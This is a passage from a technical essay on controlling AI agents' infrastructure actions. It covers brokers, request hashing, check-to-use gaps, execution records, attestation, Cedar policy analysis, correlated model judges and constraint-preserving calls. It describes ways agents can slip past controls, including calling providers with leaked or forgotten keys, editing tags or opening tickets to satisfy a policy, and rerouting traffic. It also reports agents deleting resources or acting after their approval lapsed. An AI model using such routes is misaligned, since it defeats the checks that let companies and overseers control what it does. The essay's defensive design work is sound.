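6. The broker activates the resource if its actual powers fit the policy.

The agent receives a handle, a reference that works only through the broker, and never receives the new key or password. Even if the agent keeps the handle for months, each later use requires a single-use permit, and the broker checks the policy and the resource's history again before accepting the permit.

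In the sixth step, the broker considers everything the agent already has. A policy might let an agent read sensitive data or publish to the web, but not both, and checking each resource separately would miss the combination. This step also catches an agent that signs up for four free workers under four names when the policy allows one, which a budget wouldn't stop because the workers are free. After a refund, the credential that came with the purchase may still work, so the broker counts it against the agent's allowance until there is proof that it doesn't.

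Zhu and Wang tested the design on 60 constructed cases that covered paid services, usage quotas, computing environments, credentials and new agents. It accepted all 20 harmless cases and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, which covered only details such as the amount or the terms of the order, accepted all 60. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases to pass these simpler checks, so the results don't show how often real systems fail.

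A second test used parts of two real coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to send requests to the broker, which could start containers (isolated environments for running programs). The broker sent no unauthorized command to start a container in any of 16 unsafe attempts, and both harmless requests succeeded. No language model chose the requests and no cloud provider was involved, so the test shows that the parts work together on one computer, but not that the design would withstand an agent trying to get around it.

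The design also depends on information that is hard to get. Zhu and Wang examined 32 published descriptions of payment, agent and tool interfaces, and none supplied all 39 pieces of information needed to activate a resource. Someone would have to write and maintain a resolver for each provider.

Quarantine fails if the agent calls the provider directly, because the provider then sends any new key straight to the agent. A broker that forwards the agent's calls also receives the responses, so it can hold back a new key. Until a company has such a broker and the resolvers to go with it, it is safer to refuse agents any credential that can create keys, accounts or roles.

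## Whether the action carried out is the one approved

A broker can check a valid proof and issue a narrow credential, and the company may still lose the wrong machine. Three claims are easy to confuse:

- The agent is who it says it is.
- This request satisfies the policy.
- This request is what the system carried out.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, whose zero-knowledge relation covers identity and policy, stress that a valid proof doesn't imply that the executed request is the approved one. The agent makes the proof before the request is executed, so the proof can't constrain what any software does afterward. The same is true of a derivation or a vote.

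Suppose that at 10:00 the agent signs its request with its own key and submits a valid derivation for terminating machine 17. A faulty program between the verifier and the cloud provider might still send a call that terminates machine 18 instead. Customers might start using machine 17 at 10:03, a minute before it is terminated. Or the agent might find an old access key and use it to terminate machine 18. In each case, an auditor who rechecked the derivation would find no error in it.

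### When the request changes after approval

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about three agent products: OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. The vendors have fixed all the flaws described. In 12 of the advisories, the product did something the approval had never covered, even though nothing had changed since the approval was given. Cursor showed users a command but hid some of its arguments. OpenClaw accepted an approval to run something on one computer as permission to run it on another. Claude Code users who approved a plugin at a fixed version could instead get the latest code from a branch with the same name. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are poor evidence of how common such flaws are, but they show how many details are part of a request.

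The remedy is to hash the full request at approval and again just before execution. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández define the hash as

*h*_q = Hash(Encode(*domain*, *tool*, *operation*, *resource*, *arguments*)),

where Encode is a canonical encoding, which gives every request exactly one form as a string of bytes. Without it, a harmless difference such as the order of two fields would change the hash, and the executing component would refuse an approved request. A worse problem is that two programs may read the same bytes differently. Suppose a request contains the field "machine" twice, first with the value 17 and then with 18. If the verifier reads the first value and the executing component reads the last, the hashes match and the company loses machine 18. A canonical encoding rules out duplicate fields.

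The executing component has to compute the second hash from the call it is about to send, because a copy supplied by the agent could differ from that call. Some popular software links approvals to calls more loosely. Santos-Grueiro found that the approval feature of LangChain, a framework for building agents, matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in a list. OpenAI's Agents SDK looks up each approval by the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments, which is closer to what machine 17 needs.

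Hashing takes almost no time, but someone has to decide for each tool what counts as part of the request. A hash of "run script.sh" doesn't cover the script's contents, and in one of the OpenClaw flaws an approval stayed valid after the script was rewritten. A hash that covers too much causes needless refusals.

*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes that people or policies approve the result rather than the action. The application lists which objects may change, how they may change and what must stay the same, and the system compares the agent's execution with that list. An approval also lapses if the relevant circumstances change. For example, if a company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor, the approval no longer authorizes the payment.

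### When the facts change between check and use

Security researchers call this problem "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) is the first study of it in language-model agents. The study uses 66 existing benchmark tasks, such as handling email or bank payments, that each need at least two tool calls. In 56 of them, a later call relies on information from an earlier call still being accurate.

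The gap between two such calls averaged about 1.8 seconds, because the model had to read the first result and choose its next step. Combining the two calls into a single tool cut the gap to 0.08 seconds, but a customer can still connect to machine 17 in that time. All three of Lilienthal and Hong's defenses together reduced the share of runs with the weakness only from 12% to 8%.

Waiting for a person's approval makes the gap between the policy check and the action much longer. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) gives the example of a team that may spend 10 credits and has already spent 9. Two requests for one credit each arrive together, and both pass because the system checks each against the same total. If both go ahead, the team will have spent 11. If one request waits for a manager's approval, the system has to check the total again after the manager approves.

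Only a check that is atomic with the action closes the gap, which is why PCFS tests its deferred conditions at the moment of access. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on 16 infrastructure operations, such as restarting a job or deleting a file, in a PostgreSQL database, changing the data at the worst possible moment. When the software checked the data and then wrote to it in a separate step, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe change, the same share as with no check.

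Three kinds of check built into the write itself let no unsafe change through under the declared conditions. They differed in how many harmless changes they mistook for dangerous ones:

| The write fails if | Harmless changes that blocked the action | A change that would block terminating machine 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the system has changed | 100% | Somebody renames machine 40 |
| Anything about this resource has changed | 80% | Somebody corrects machine 17's description |
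| A stated condition no longer holds | 0% | Customers start using machine 17 |

The 80% mostly reflects the mix of changes in the test, since this check blocks every change to the resource and ignores all others. Speed hardly matters, as even the check on stated conditions took only 0.19 milliseconds. The main drawback of checking stated conditions is that somebody must think of every one. Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, and the check missed all five. For a permanent action like a termination, it seems better to refuse after any change to the machine and let the agent ask again.

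The agent shouldn't supply the version number that such a check compares. When Zheng and colleagues used the number the model had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some small models often wrote a wrong number that happened to match the new state. There were no unsafe writes when the software recorded which version it had shown the model and used that number instead.

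A recheck also has to confirm that the same approval is both still in force and matches the machine's current state. Suppose that on Monday Dana approves terminating machine 17. On Tuesday an engineer attaches another disk, and Dana approves the termination again for the machine's new state, then withdraws this second approval. If the recheck tests the two conditions separately, Monday's approval meets the first and Tuesday's meets the second, so the recheck could pass even though Dana doesn't currently approve of terminating the machine as it now is. Santos-Grueiro prevents this by requiring every piece of evidence to name the approval it belongs to.

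If one service keeps the approvals and another controls the resource, neither can lock the other's data. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a reservation, a single-use permit that the approval service issues for the exact action. The resource service uses up the permit in the same step as it makes the change. The whole exchange took about 50 milliseconds. However, a reservation stays usable until it expires, even if the approval is withdrawn. Reservations also work badly when many agents try to change the same resource. When 16 workers tried to change one record at once, only one succeeded, because its change made the version in the other 15 reservations out of date.

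AWS doesn't accept such reservations, so customers can still connect to machine 17 between the broker's last check and the termination. *Matoi* (2026) reports the same limit in a trial with the code-hosting service GitHub, where withdrawing an approval couldn't recall a request already sent. The company therefore has to block new connections first.

Agents can't be relied on to notice such changes themselves. Santos-Grueiro gave five models tasks with instructions to act only while their approval and its conditions still held, then changed the approval or one of its conditions partway through. When the models weren't told of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 of 36 tasks without authority, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30. When they were told, the numbers fell to 1 and 0. Notices are worth sending, but an approval can also lapse after the agent last checks it.

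### When the agent takes another route

The PocketOS agent called the cloud provider directly with a token it had found. If an agent can do the same with an old key to the company's account, it can terminate any machine the key covers without a verifier checking the request. The same problem arises if the agent can use a second account that isn't connected to the broker.

Complete mediation means that every route to a protected resource passes through the enforcement point. The simplest way to do this is to keep all credentials in the executing component, so that the agent can only send requests to that component. The company then has to find and cancel every other key, including those in scripts, in backups and on employees' laptops, and connect the executing component to every tool the agent needs.

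The organization-wide deny rules that can restrict a broker on AWS can also block terminations by every role and user except the executing component's role. Terminations attempted with a forgotten key would then fail, unless the key belongs to the organization's management account, where such rules don't apply.

An agent can sometimes cause a forbidden effect through an operation that doesn't appear to cause it. For example, AWS can keep a group of machines at a chosen size, so an agent with permission to shrink the group can make AWS terminate a machine without calling the termination operation. The rule has to cover every operation that can have the forbidden effect, and somebody has to update it when the provider adds another.

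### Proof of Execution

Rhodes and Kang (2026), in *Proof of Execution*, combine the approval, the action and its history in a single record, *x* = (*C*, *T*, *R*):

- *C* is a contract that fixes who may act, with which capabilities, under which version of the policy and for how long.
- *T* is a stream of signed events, including each decision and each action, linked by hashes.
- *R* is the context needed to replay the run, such as the versions of the model and tools, random seeds, and the outside data the agent received.

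Separate components do the work. The agent proposes actions, a gateway approves or refuses them, an effector carries them out, and a recorder signs the events. A validator checks that the record is well formed and then applies five tests:

| What the record must show | Failure it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The run began with a signed approval under a valid contract | The contract had already expired |
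| Every action with an effect has its own approval from the gateway | The effector terminated a machine after an approval that covered only looking it up |
| Nothing took effect after a refusal | The gateway refused a termination, but it happened anyway |
| The signatures and hash links are intact | Somebody deleted an event |
| The replay data match the hashes in the events | Somebody replaced the inventory data the agent had used |

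The test of the gateway's approval checks that the action's capability falls within the approved scope, but doesn't separately compare the resources. If the capability is "terminate machines", an approval meant for machine 17 would also match an event that terminated machine 18. To prevent this, a company would have to define a separate capability for each machine or compare hashes of the full requests.

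The validator also can't detect an action that is missing from the record. Rhodes and Kang address this with a lemma, which has four conditions:

1. Only the effector's credentials can make lasting changes within the system's declared boundary.
2. Before each change, the effector sends an event to the recorder and waits for a signed acknowledgment.
3. No other credentials can make such changes.
4. Nobody has compromised the recorder's signing key.

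If all four hold, then every change *m* has an event *e* with

Seal(*e*) < Commit(*m*),

which means that the recorder sealed the event before the change took effect. The proof is short. Every change has to go through the effector, the effector can't proceed without an acknowledgment, and nobody can forge one. The lemma is useful because nobody can tell from a log whether something is missing from it, but a company can investigate who holds which credentials.

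The converse of the lemma is false. If the effector crashes after the acknowledgment but before acting, the record contains a termination that never happened. The four conditions also don't require the effector to describe its action accurately, so a faulty effector could record "terminate machine 17", get its acknowledgment, and terminate machine 18.

Rhodes and Kang then bound the chance that an attacker can produce a record that passes every test although the run broke one of the guarantees:

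Pr[attack succeeds] ≤ negl + ε_tc + ε_dep + ε_clock

The term negl is the negligible chance of forging a signature or finding two inputs with the same hash. The other three depend on how well the company runs the system:

- ε_tc is the chance that an action escapes the record, for example because somebody leaked a credential.
- ε_dep is the chance that an undeclared input influenced the run, so that a replay gives a different result.
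- ε_clock is the chance that the recorder's clock runs backward, which could make an expired contract look valid.

Rhodes and Kang give no values for these terms, and a company would have trouble estimating them. If the agent can reach a forgotten key, ε_tc could be large no matter how good the cryptography is. The formula is more useful as a list of what can go wrong than as a number. It also assumes that nobody has compromised the gateway or the recorder.

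If the record passes, the system issues a signed certificate containing hashes of the contract, events and replay context. Other software can wait for it before starting the next step. The certificate comes after the run, so only the gateway can prevent a bad termination. The validator doesn't check whether facts such as traffic had changed since the gateway's decision, so it would accept the termination of machine 17 even if the machine was busy, as long as the contract was still valid.

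The prototype added about 2.7 milliseconds per run, which made a single short call 66% slower but a batch of 50 parallel calls only 4% slower. A typical record of eight events compresses to 1.1 kilobytes, though the outside data needed for a replay can take up 10 to 100 times as much. Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials of each attack they tested, and the validator rejected every altered record. Their tests of bypassing the gateway used actions that left an event without a valid approval. They didn't test the harder case, which happened at PocketOS, where an agent with a leaked key acts without leaving any event.

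### Remote attestation

The company could guard against a faulty or altered effector by having hardware report which program is running. In IETF's *RFC 9334*, an attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party decides whether to trust the attester.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to show that an agent's developer ran a published safety filter. The hardware loads the program into an isolated area and computes a hash *m* of its code. The program produces a response *r* to an input *x* and computes *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*). The platform signs *m* and *d* with a key that the developer can't use. Anyone with the published code can compute its hash and check that it matches *m*.

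For machine 17, *x* could be the approved request and *r* the call that the effector sent. An auditor would then know that the published effector code had turned the request into the call. The company could also release its cloud credentials only to an effector with the right hash, which would stop an altered version before it did harm.

In Jin and colleagues' tests, the protected environment slowed the agent and its filter by 25% to 38%, and each attestation took another 98 milliseconds. The computer cost 18.5 times as much per hour as an ordinary one that could run the same agent, mainly because the isolated area needs a lot of memory. A small effector without the agent inside would probably need less memory.

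Attestation still requires the company to trust the hardware's maker and the firm that houses it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one such technology, notes that attestation proves what code was loaded but not that the code is correct. Code with a bug that terminates the wrong machine would therefore still have a valid attestation. The primer also treats physical attacks as out of scope, though researchers have carried them out successfully against current designs.

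Attestation doesn't cover authorization either. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) combines attestation with a signed record of who approved an action and its outcome. The hardware's signature covers a hash of the recorded outcome and a fresh random number. In a small trial, the check detected a simulated change of model, an old attestation and a forged outcome. The trial used emulated hardware, so it shows that the two kinds of evidence can be combined, but not that they would withstand an attack on a real machine.

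### Signed receipts

A receipt is a signed statement of what happened. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) requires each receipt to contain the action, the decision, any human approval and the outcome, in a canonical form that anyone can check offline. An auditor can then compare the approved action with the recorded outcome. However, a receipt is only as reliable as its signer, so if the effector signs its own receipts, a fault in it can produce a false one.

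In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that was called signs the receipt instead. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log that makes later changes detectable. For machine 17, the cloud provider would sign hashes of the call it received and the response it gave, and the company could compare the call with the approved request. Neither the agent nor its operator could forge the receipt. Creating a receipt takes the service about 0.45 milliseconds, not counting the time to send it to the log.

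The scheme depends on services that are honest and willing to take part, and Figuera writes that none had adopted it by 2026. The log can prove that it contains a particular receipt, but not that it has returned every receipt the owner asked for.

These receipts would also miss the forgotten key, because the owner looks them up by the hash of the token the agent used and so must already know about that token. The provider's log of the account is more useful here because it can list terminations made with any key. If the company compares that log with its approvals every few minutes, a termination without an approval shows that it missed a route, though by then it has lost the machine.

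## What a valid proof leaves unproved

Suppose the company has closed every other route, so nobody can terminate machine 17 without an approval. It can still lose a machine it needed. "The proof is valid" and "the action is acceptable" are different statements, and it takes six premises to get from one to the other:

| Premise | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The policy permits only acceptable actions | The rule about idle machines also covers one that the company needs once a month |
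| The facts are true and complete | A broken monitor reports that a busy machine has no traffic |
| The checker accepts only correct proofs | A bug lets a faulty step through |
| The credential allows no more than the verifier approved | The session policy covers every machine |
| The approved action is the one carried out | A faulty program terminates machine 18 |
| Acceptable actions add up to an acceptable whole | Three harmless changes together take a service down |

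Small proof checkers address the premise about the checker, narrow session policies address the one about the credential, and hashes of the full request address the one about the execution. Engineers can build and test these without knowing much about the company's business. The premises about the policy, the facts and the combined effect of many actions are harder to address, because they concern what the company wants and what its machines are doing.

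### A correct proof from a wrong rule

Suppose machine 17 sends out the company's invoices on the first of every month and does nothing in between. On the 20th, it has been idle for nineteen days, five more than the policy requires. The agent's team owns it, and it has no production label because the company uses that label only for machines that customers connect to. All the policy's conditions hold, so the agent gets its credential, and next month no invoices go out.

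No software failed, and every statement in the proof was true. Whoever wrote the rule assumed that a machine that has been quiet for two weeks is unused, which is usually true. An auditor who rechecks the derivation will only confirm that the agent had permission.

More elaborate rules can fail in the same way. Ciliberto and colleagues, whose agents must attach a proof to every tool call, imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could prove that each booking satisfies the contract and still arrange a useless trip.

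### Proving properties of the policy

One reply is to prove things about the policy itself before any agent relies on it. AWS designed its policy language Cedar with this in mind. According to *Cedar* (2024), the language is restricted enough for software to translate policies into logical formulas without losing or adding anything. A Cedar policy set contains "permit" and "forbid" rules, and it allows a request if at least one permit rule and no forbid rule applies. The rule about idle machines might look like this:

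```
permit (principal, action == Action::"terminate", resource)
when {
  resource.team == principal.team &&
  resource.label != "production" &&
  resource.idleDays >= 14
};
```

To analyze a policy, software treats the request as an unknown and passes the formula to an SMT solver, a program that tries to find values that make a formula true or prove that none exist. The formula might describe a request that the policy allows but shouldn't. Any values the solver finds then describe a specific request that somebody can examine. If the solver proves that there are none, no such request is possible, which no number of test cases could establish.

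Torlak (2026), in *SymCert*, describes five analyses that AWS uses in a service for checking Cedar policies. The company could apply each of them to its rules on terminations:

| Analysis | Question for the company |
|---|---|
| Denies all | Has an edit left agents unable to terminate anything? |
| Allows all | Can any agent terminate any machine? |
| Implies | Does the new policy allow only what the old one allowed? |
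| Equivalent | Does the rewritten policy allow exactly the same requests? |
| Disjoint | Does the policy allow anything on a list of forbidden requests? |

The last analysis could have saved the invoices. An engineer writes a second policy that allows only what must never happen, such as terminating a machine with a scheduled job, and uses a solver to check whether any request satisfies both policies. The solver returns a request to terminate a machine that belongs to the agent's team, has no production label, has been idle for nineteen days, and has a job due on the first. The engineer adds a condition to the original policy and runs the analysis again.

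Comparing versions of a policy catches mistakes made while editing. In an example from AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis*, a photo-sharing service lets people view their own photos and any public photo. A developer splits this rule into three simpler ones, one of which forbids access to private photos. The analysis shows that the new version, which looks equivalent, is stricter because owners can no longer open their own private photos.

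An analysis can be wrong, so Torlak used the proof checker Lean to prove two things about all five analyses. If an analysis reports that a property holds, no request breaks it, and if it reports a counterexample, the counterexample is real. The proofs assume that the solver works correctly. They took 505 hours for the framework and another seven for the five analyses. Torlak tried a demonstration tool on eight published example applications and found likely mistakes in three, such as rules that had no effect because another rule already covered the same requests. A typical query took less than 60 milliseconds, so a company could run many queries every time it edits a policy.

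AWS describes a gateway that blocks an agent's tool calls unless a Cedar policy permits them. AWS's session policies use a different language, for which Torlak describes a similar tool, Zelkova. Zelkova cannot miss a violation of the property it checks, but it may report violations that aren't real.

These tools check only the properties that somebody states. If nobody remembers that some machines run monthly jobs, nobody writes the second policy, and the analysis passes. If the company's data doesn't record scheduled jobs, nobody can state the property in Cedar. AWS's Byron Cook overlooks this in Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*. He warns about agents that are technically authorized to do something their designers never intended, then says that formal verification eliminates the risk "by proving no such risk can exist". But the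 proof rules out only violations of the stated property, and the gap he describes often exists because nobody thought to state the relevant one.

A sensible practice is to keep a list of things that must never happen, add to it after every incident and near miss, and check each new version of the policy against the whole list. The list will never be complete, but it should keep the company from repeating mistakes.

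### Facts that nobody checked

The proof for machine 17 relies on Inventory's signed statement that the machine is unused, but it doesn't check whether that statement is true. Suppose the program that reports traffic from machine 17 crashed three weeks ago, and Inventory records missing reports as zero. Inventory will then sign a statement that the machine is unused even if it is busy, and the proof will still pass.

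Votes and zero-knowledge proofs have the same weakness because both depend on the facts they receive. As He and Yu acknowledge, their decision record "may faithfully encode the wrong basis for authorization" if the ownership or dependency data are stale or incomplete.

Missing facts are harder to handle than false ones. A search for services that depend on machine 17 might return nothing because there are none, because the query timed out, or because nobody ever recorded them. The policy can guard against a database failure or a crashed monitor by refusing any request that lacks a recent reading. This doesn't help with a dependency that nobody recorded. To find one, the company could stop the machine for a while before terminating it and wait for complaints. For the invoice machine, this works only if the pause includes the first of the month.

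### When the agent can write the facts

The rule accepts "machine 17 is unused" only from Inventory. But if Inventory copies its data from a place where the agent can write, the agent can put that claim there and Inventory will sign it.

Changing tags is the most likely way around the policy on termination. Suppose the company also lets the agent correct tags so that its cost reports are accurate. The agent decides that machine 17's "production" tag is a mistake and proposes to change it to "test". The policy on tags permits this, because changing a tag doesn't stop anything from running. The agent then proposes to terminate machine 17, which no longer has a production tag. Both proofs are valid. The cloud provider wouldn't notice the problem either, because its conditions check a tag's value and not who set it.

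The security company Mitiga describes an attack on Google's cloud by someone with two roles that seem harmless, one for viewing resources and one for attaching tags. The attacker attaches a tag to a resource to satisfy the condition on a more powerful permission, and gains access. Mitiga notes that many organizations don't treat tagging as a sensitive permission. It attributes the problem to how the customer set up the permissions, not to a software vulnerability.

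Tickets have the same problem. A policy might require an open change ticket that names the machine, but if the agent can open tickets, it can meet this requirement by asking twice. For each condition in a policy, the company should therefore work out how the agent could make it true:

| Condition | How the agent could make it true | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's team owns the machine | Change the owner tag | Only an administrator can change this tag |
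| The machine has no production label | Remove the label | Only an administrator can change this label |
| A change ticket names the machine | Open a ticket | Someone else must approve the ticket from their own account |
| The machine has had no traffic for fourteen days | Send its traffic elsewhere and wait | A person must consent if the agent moved the traffic |

AWS explains how to apply the first two safeguards across an organization, so that only an administrator can change a tag used for authorization once it is set. The agent can still edit tags used only for cost reports. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026), a design for controlling groups of agents, applies a similar rule to all data. Its enforcement component relies on what it observes at points it controls, such as tool wrappers. It may use the agent's own account of where a value came from for debugging, but never as the only basis for a firm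 decision.

In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the fact is true. If the agent moves the traffic to other machines, machine 17 is unused fourteen days later, and protecting the data would not help. Engineers often retire machines this way, so the policy can't simply forbid it. But fourteen days without traffic is evidence that nobody needs a machine only if the traffic stopped by itself.

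### Seven evaluators and one source

A vote like the one in He and Yu's framework helps only if the evaluators make different mistakes. Suppose each of seven evaluators looks up machine 17's dependencies in its own source, and each source independently has a 1% chance of wrongly showing none. The chance that at least four are wrong, enough for a quorum on a high-risk change, is about one in three million. If all seven use the same source, the chance is one in a hundred, the same as for a single evaluator.

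He and Yu's prototype is close to the second case. One program gathers the facts, typically with nine parallel lookups, and all seven evaluators then read the same record. They may well catch a badly written field or a misapplied rule, but if the record leaves out a dependency, they all rely on the same incomplete information. He and Yu admit that evaluators with a common data source or blind spot protect less than their number suggests.

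Using different AI models as evaluators helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The number of independent votes that the panel was worth is

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, *φ* is 0 and every vote counts. If the judges always err together, *φ* is 1 and the panel is worth one vote. Kohli measured *φ* = 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6.

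The panel of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so even a unanimous vote would be weak evidence for justifying a permanent action.

The nine were older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but other panels gave similar results. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports that 32 judges were worth only about two votes by this measure. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 votes from 21 judges, with a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between families. Li and colleagues also found that replacing one or two of a panel's strongest but most similar models with weaker, different ones could make the panel more diverse and slightly more accurate.

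These studies tested language models on questions about text, so their figures don't apply to He and Yu's mix of policy checks, simulators and people. These evaluators may be more independent because they are of different kinds. The company would gain most from giving some of them separate evidence. For example, one dependency evaluator could read the inventory while the other looks at live network connections.

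### Three permitted actions and an outage

Even with a sound policy and true facts, actions that are harmless one at a time can do harm together. Suppose an online shop runs on two servers, each of which can handle 1,000 requests a second. The cloud provider automatically adds up to two more when traffic rises, and one spare server stands ready. The shop gets 600 requests a second at night and 1,500 in the morning. One night an agent makes three changes:

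| Change | Why the policy permits it | Requests per second the shop could handle afterward |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 5,000 |
| Stop the provider from adding servers, to save money | The running servers can handle the current traffic | 3,000 |
| Terminate the spare | It has had no traffic for fourteen days | 2,000 |
| Take one server offline until noon for repairs | The other server is healthy and can handle the current traffic | 1,000 |

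In the morning the remaining server gets 1,500 requests a second and the shop goes down. Any two of these changes would have left enough capacity. Rechecking the facts at the moment of each action wouldn't have helped, because they were all true.

*Securing Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an agent speeds up several hospital discharges that are each justified but together break a limit on observation time. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) lists attacks with the same structure, such as weakening a configuration a little at a time, and concludes that checking each action is necessary but not sufficient.

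One remedy is to let the decision depend on what the agent has already done. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) compares two versions of a policy engine on 500 requests that were each valid alone. The version without memory approved all 500, while the version that considered earlier requests approved two, began escalating after three actions and refused requests after eleven. According to the paper, any engine without memory, including Cedar, would approve all 500, but this is true of Cedar only if it isn't given the history. An application could store the number of recent terminations as an attribute of the agent, and a rule could limit that number. Such limits catch an agent that repeats the same action, but they would probably miss three different changes in one night.

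*Sapien* (2026) treats a policy as a rule about the whole sequence of calls and results. If a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week, a plain list of permitted tools has to include the one that sends money, which lets the agent pay anyone. A policy that uses earlier results can require that the recipient appear in last week's transactions. *Sapien* acknowledges that this still leaves a gap, because no exact rule can determine, for example, whether an email faithfully summarizes a document.

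### Calls that must preserve a constraint

Ciliberto and colleagues handle sequences differently. The parties state a constraint that must always hold, and the agent has to prove that each call preserves it. For the shop, the constraint could be that capacity never falls below 1,500 requests a second. The first two changes pass because they leave 3,000 and 2,000. The third would leave 1,000, so no proof exists and the Airlock, the program that checks the proofs, refuses the call. The same happens in any other order, because whichever change comes last breaks the constraint. The agent can let the provider add servers again and then take the server offline.

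The Airlock works out what the agent must prove from three things: the constraint *C*, a function View that gives the part of the state the agent can see, and a model *D* for each tool. *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that a call with input *i*, made in state *s*, might pass through or end in state *s*′. If the agent currently sees *v*, it must prove:

For every state *s* in which View(*s*) = *v* and *C*(*s*) holds, *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) holds for at least one *s*′, and *C*(*s*′) holds for every such *s*′.

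The proof must cover every state *s* that looks the same to the agent, because the agent may not see everything, and every result *s*′, because the tool may behave in several ways. There must also be at least one *s*′. Otherwise, if the model listed no results for a call, "every possible result is acceptable" would be true only because there were no results to check.

A model may include results that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can. For the shop, somebody would have to specify:

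- **Intermediate states.** A tool that replaces a server may shut down the old one before the new one starts, so capacity dips during the call.
- **Failures.** A call may time out after it has taken effect.
- **Outside changes.** A server may crash while the call is running.

Each addition makes the models more realistic and the Airlock stricter. If the model allows one server to crash at any moment, the agent can no longer terminate the spare after the first change, because a crash would then leave capacity for only 1,000 requests until the provider replaced the server. If the model leaves out crashes, the agent gets its proof even though a crash could still reduce the shop's capacity to that level.

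Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraint then holds at every instant, even if the agent is malicious. They have also formalized the framework in Lean and published the proofs. The theorem assumes that the checker and the Airlock work correctly, that the models cover everything that can happen, and that the agent has no other way to act. It also requires the Airlock's own control routine, which runs between the agent's calls, to preserve the constraint.

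This is a real advance because the premise that acceptable actions add up to an acceptable whole now follows from the other assumptions, but the premises about facts and policy remain. To conclude that the shop itself is safe, Ciliberto and colleagues also have to assume "fidelity", that the Airlock's records describe the world correctly, and "adequacy", that the constraint is enough to protect what the parties care about. Part of adequacy can be proved by arithmetic. For example, a company might reserve money for payments at two providers. If each provider charges no more than its reservation, and the reservations together stay within the budget, the total charges will also stay within the budget, but no proof can establish that the budget was the right thing to limit.

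Some conditions can't be written as formulas, such as whether a hotel suits a family. The parties can appoint an expert, such as a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and agree to treat its verdict as the truth. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that a hotel could write its description to win a good verdict.

The paper contains no practical evaluation, so nobody knows how often agents would find the proofs in time or how much work the models would take. It does specify what such a test should measure, including how many tasks the agent completes and how many calls the Airlock rejects, so that a system can't succeed by rejecting everything.

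The framework also covers only one agent under one contract. If a second agent can remove servers from the shop by another route, the first agent's models must include those removals as outside changes that could happen at any time, and the Airlock would have to refuse almost everything. To avoid this, the company would need to send all changes to the shop's capacity through the same Airlock.

### Limiting the harm when judgment fails

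Defenders of these schemes can argue that they are worth having even though policies have gaps, facts are sometimes false and evaluators err together. An agent with standing access also depends on somebody's judgment, usually its own, and when that judgment fails, the agent can damage anything its role covers. In He and Yu's simulation, one role in twenty covered at least 1,120 resources. By contrast, if a verifier wrongly approves the termination of machine 17, the company loses only that machine.

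This argument is strong because it needs far fewer premises than the full list. Even if the policy is wrong and the facts are false, the limit holds as long as the credential is narrow, the system carries out only the approved action, and the agent has no other means of access. The PocketOS agent might have made the same misjudgment under any of these schemes, but with a credential that covered only one staging volume, the company would have lost only a test copy.

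However, a limit on each action doesn't limit the total. If the verifier wrongly approves one request in a thousand and the company's agents make twenty a day, the company loses something about every fifty days. If the mistake is in the policy, the errors will come close together, because every machine that runs a monthly job satisfies the faulty rule at about the same time. An agent that works through the night could get a separate, valid approval to terminate each one. The broker should also cap the number of terminations per day, so that somebody has a chance to notice the first few.

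Even a credential limited to one resource can allow a large loss, depending on the resource. If an agent is approved to delete a single storage volume, and that volume holds the only copy of the customer database, the company loses the database when the agent deletes it. The company needs a way to undo the deletion of such resources, like the delay that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion, or a rule that bars agents from deleting them at all.
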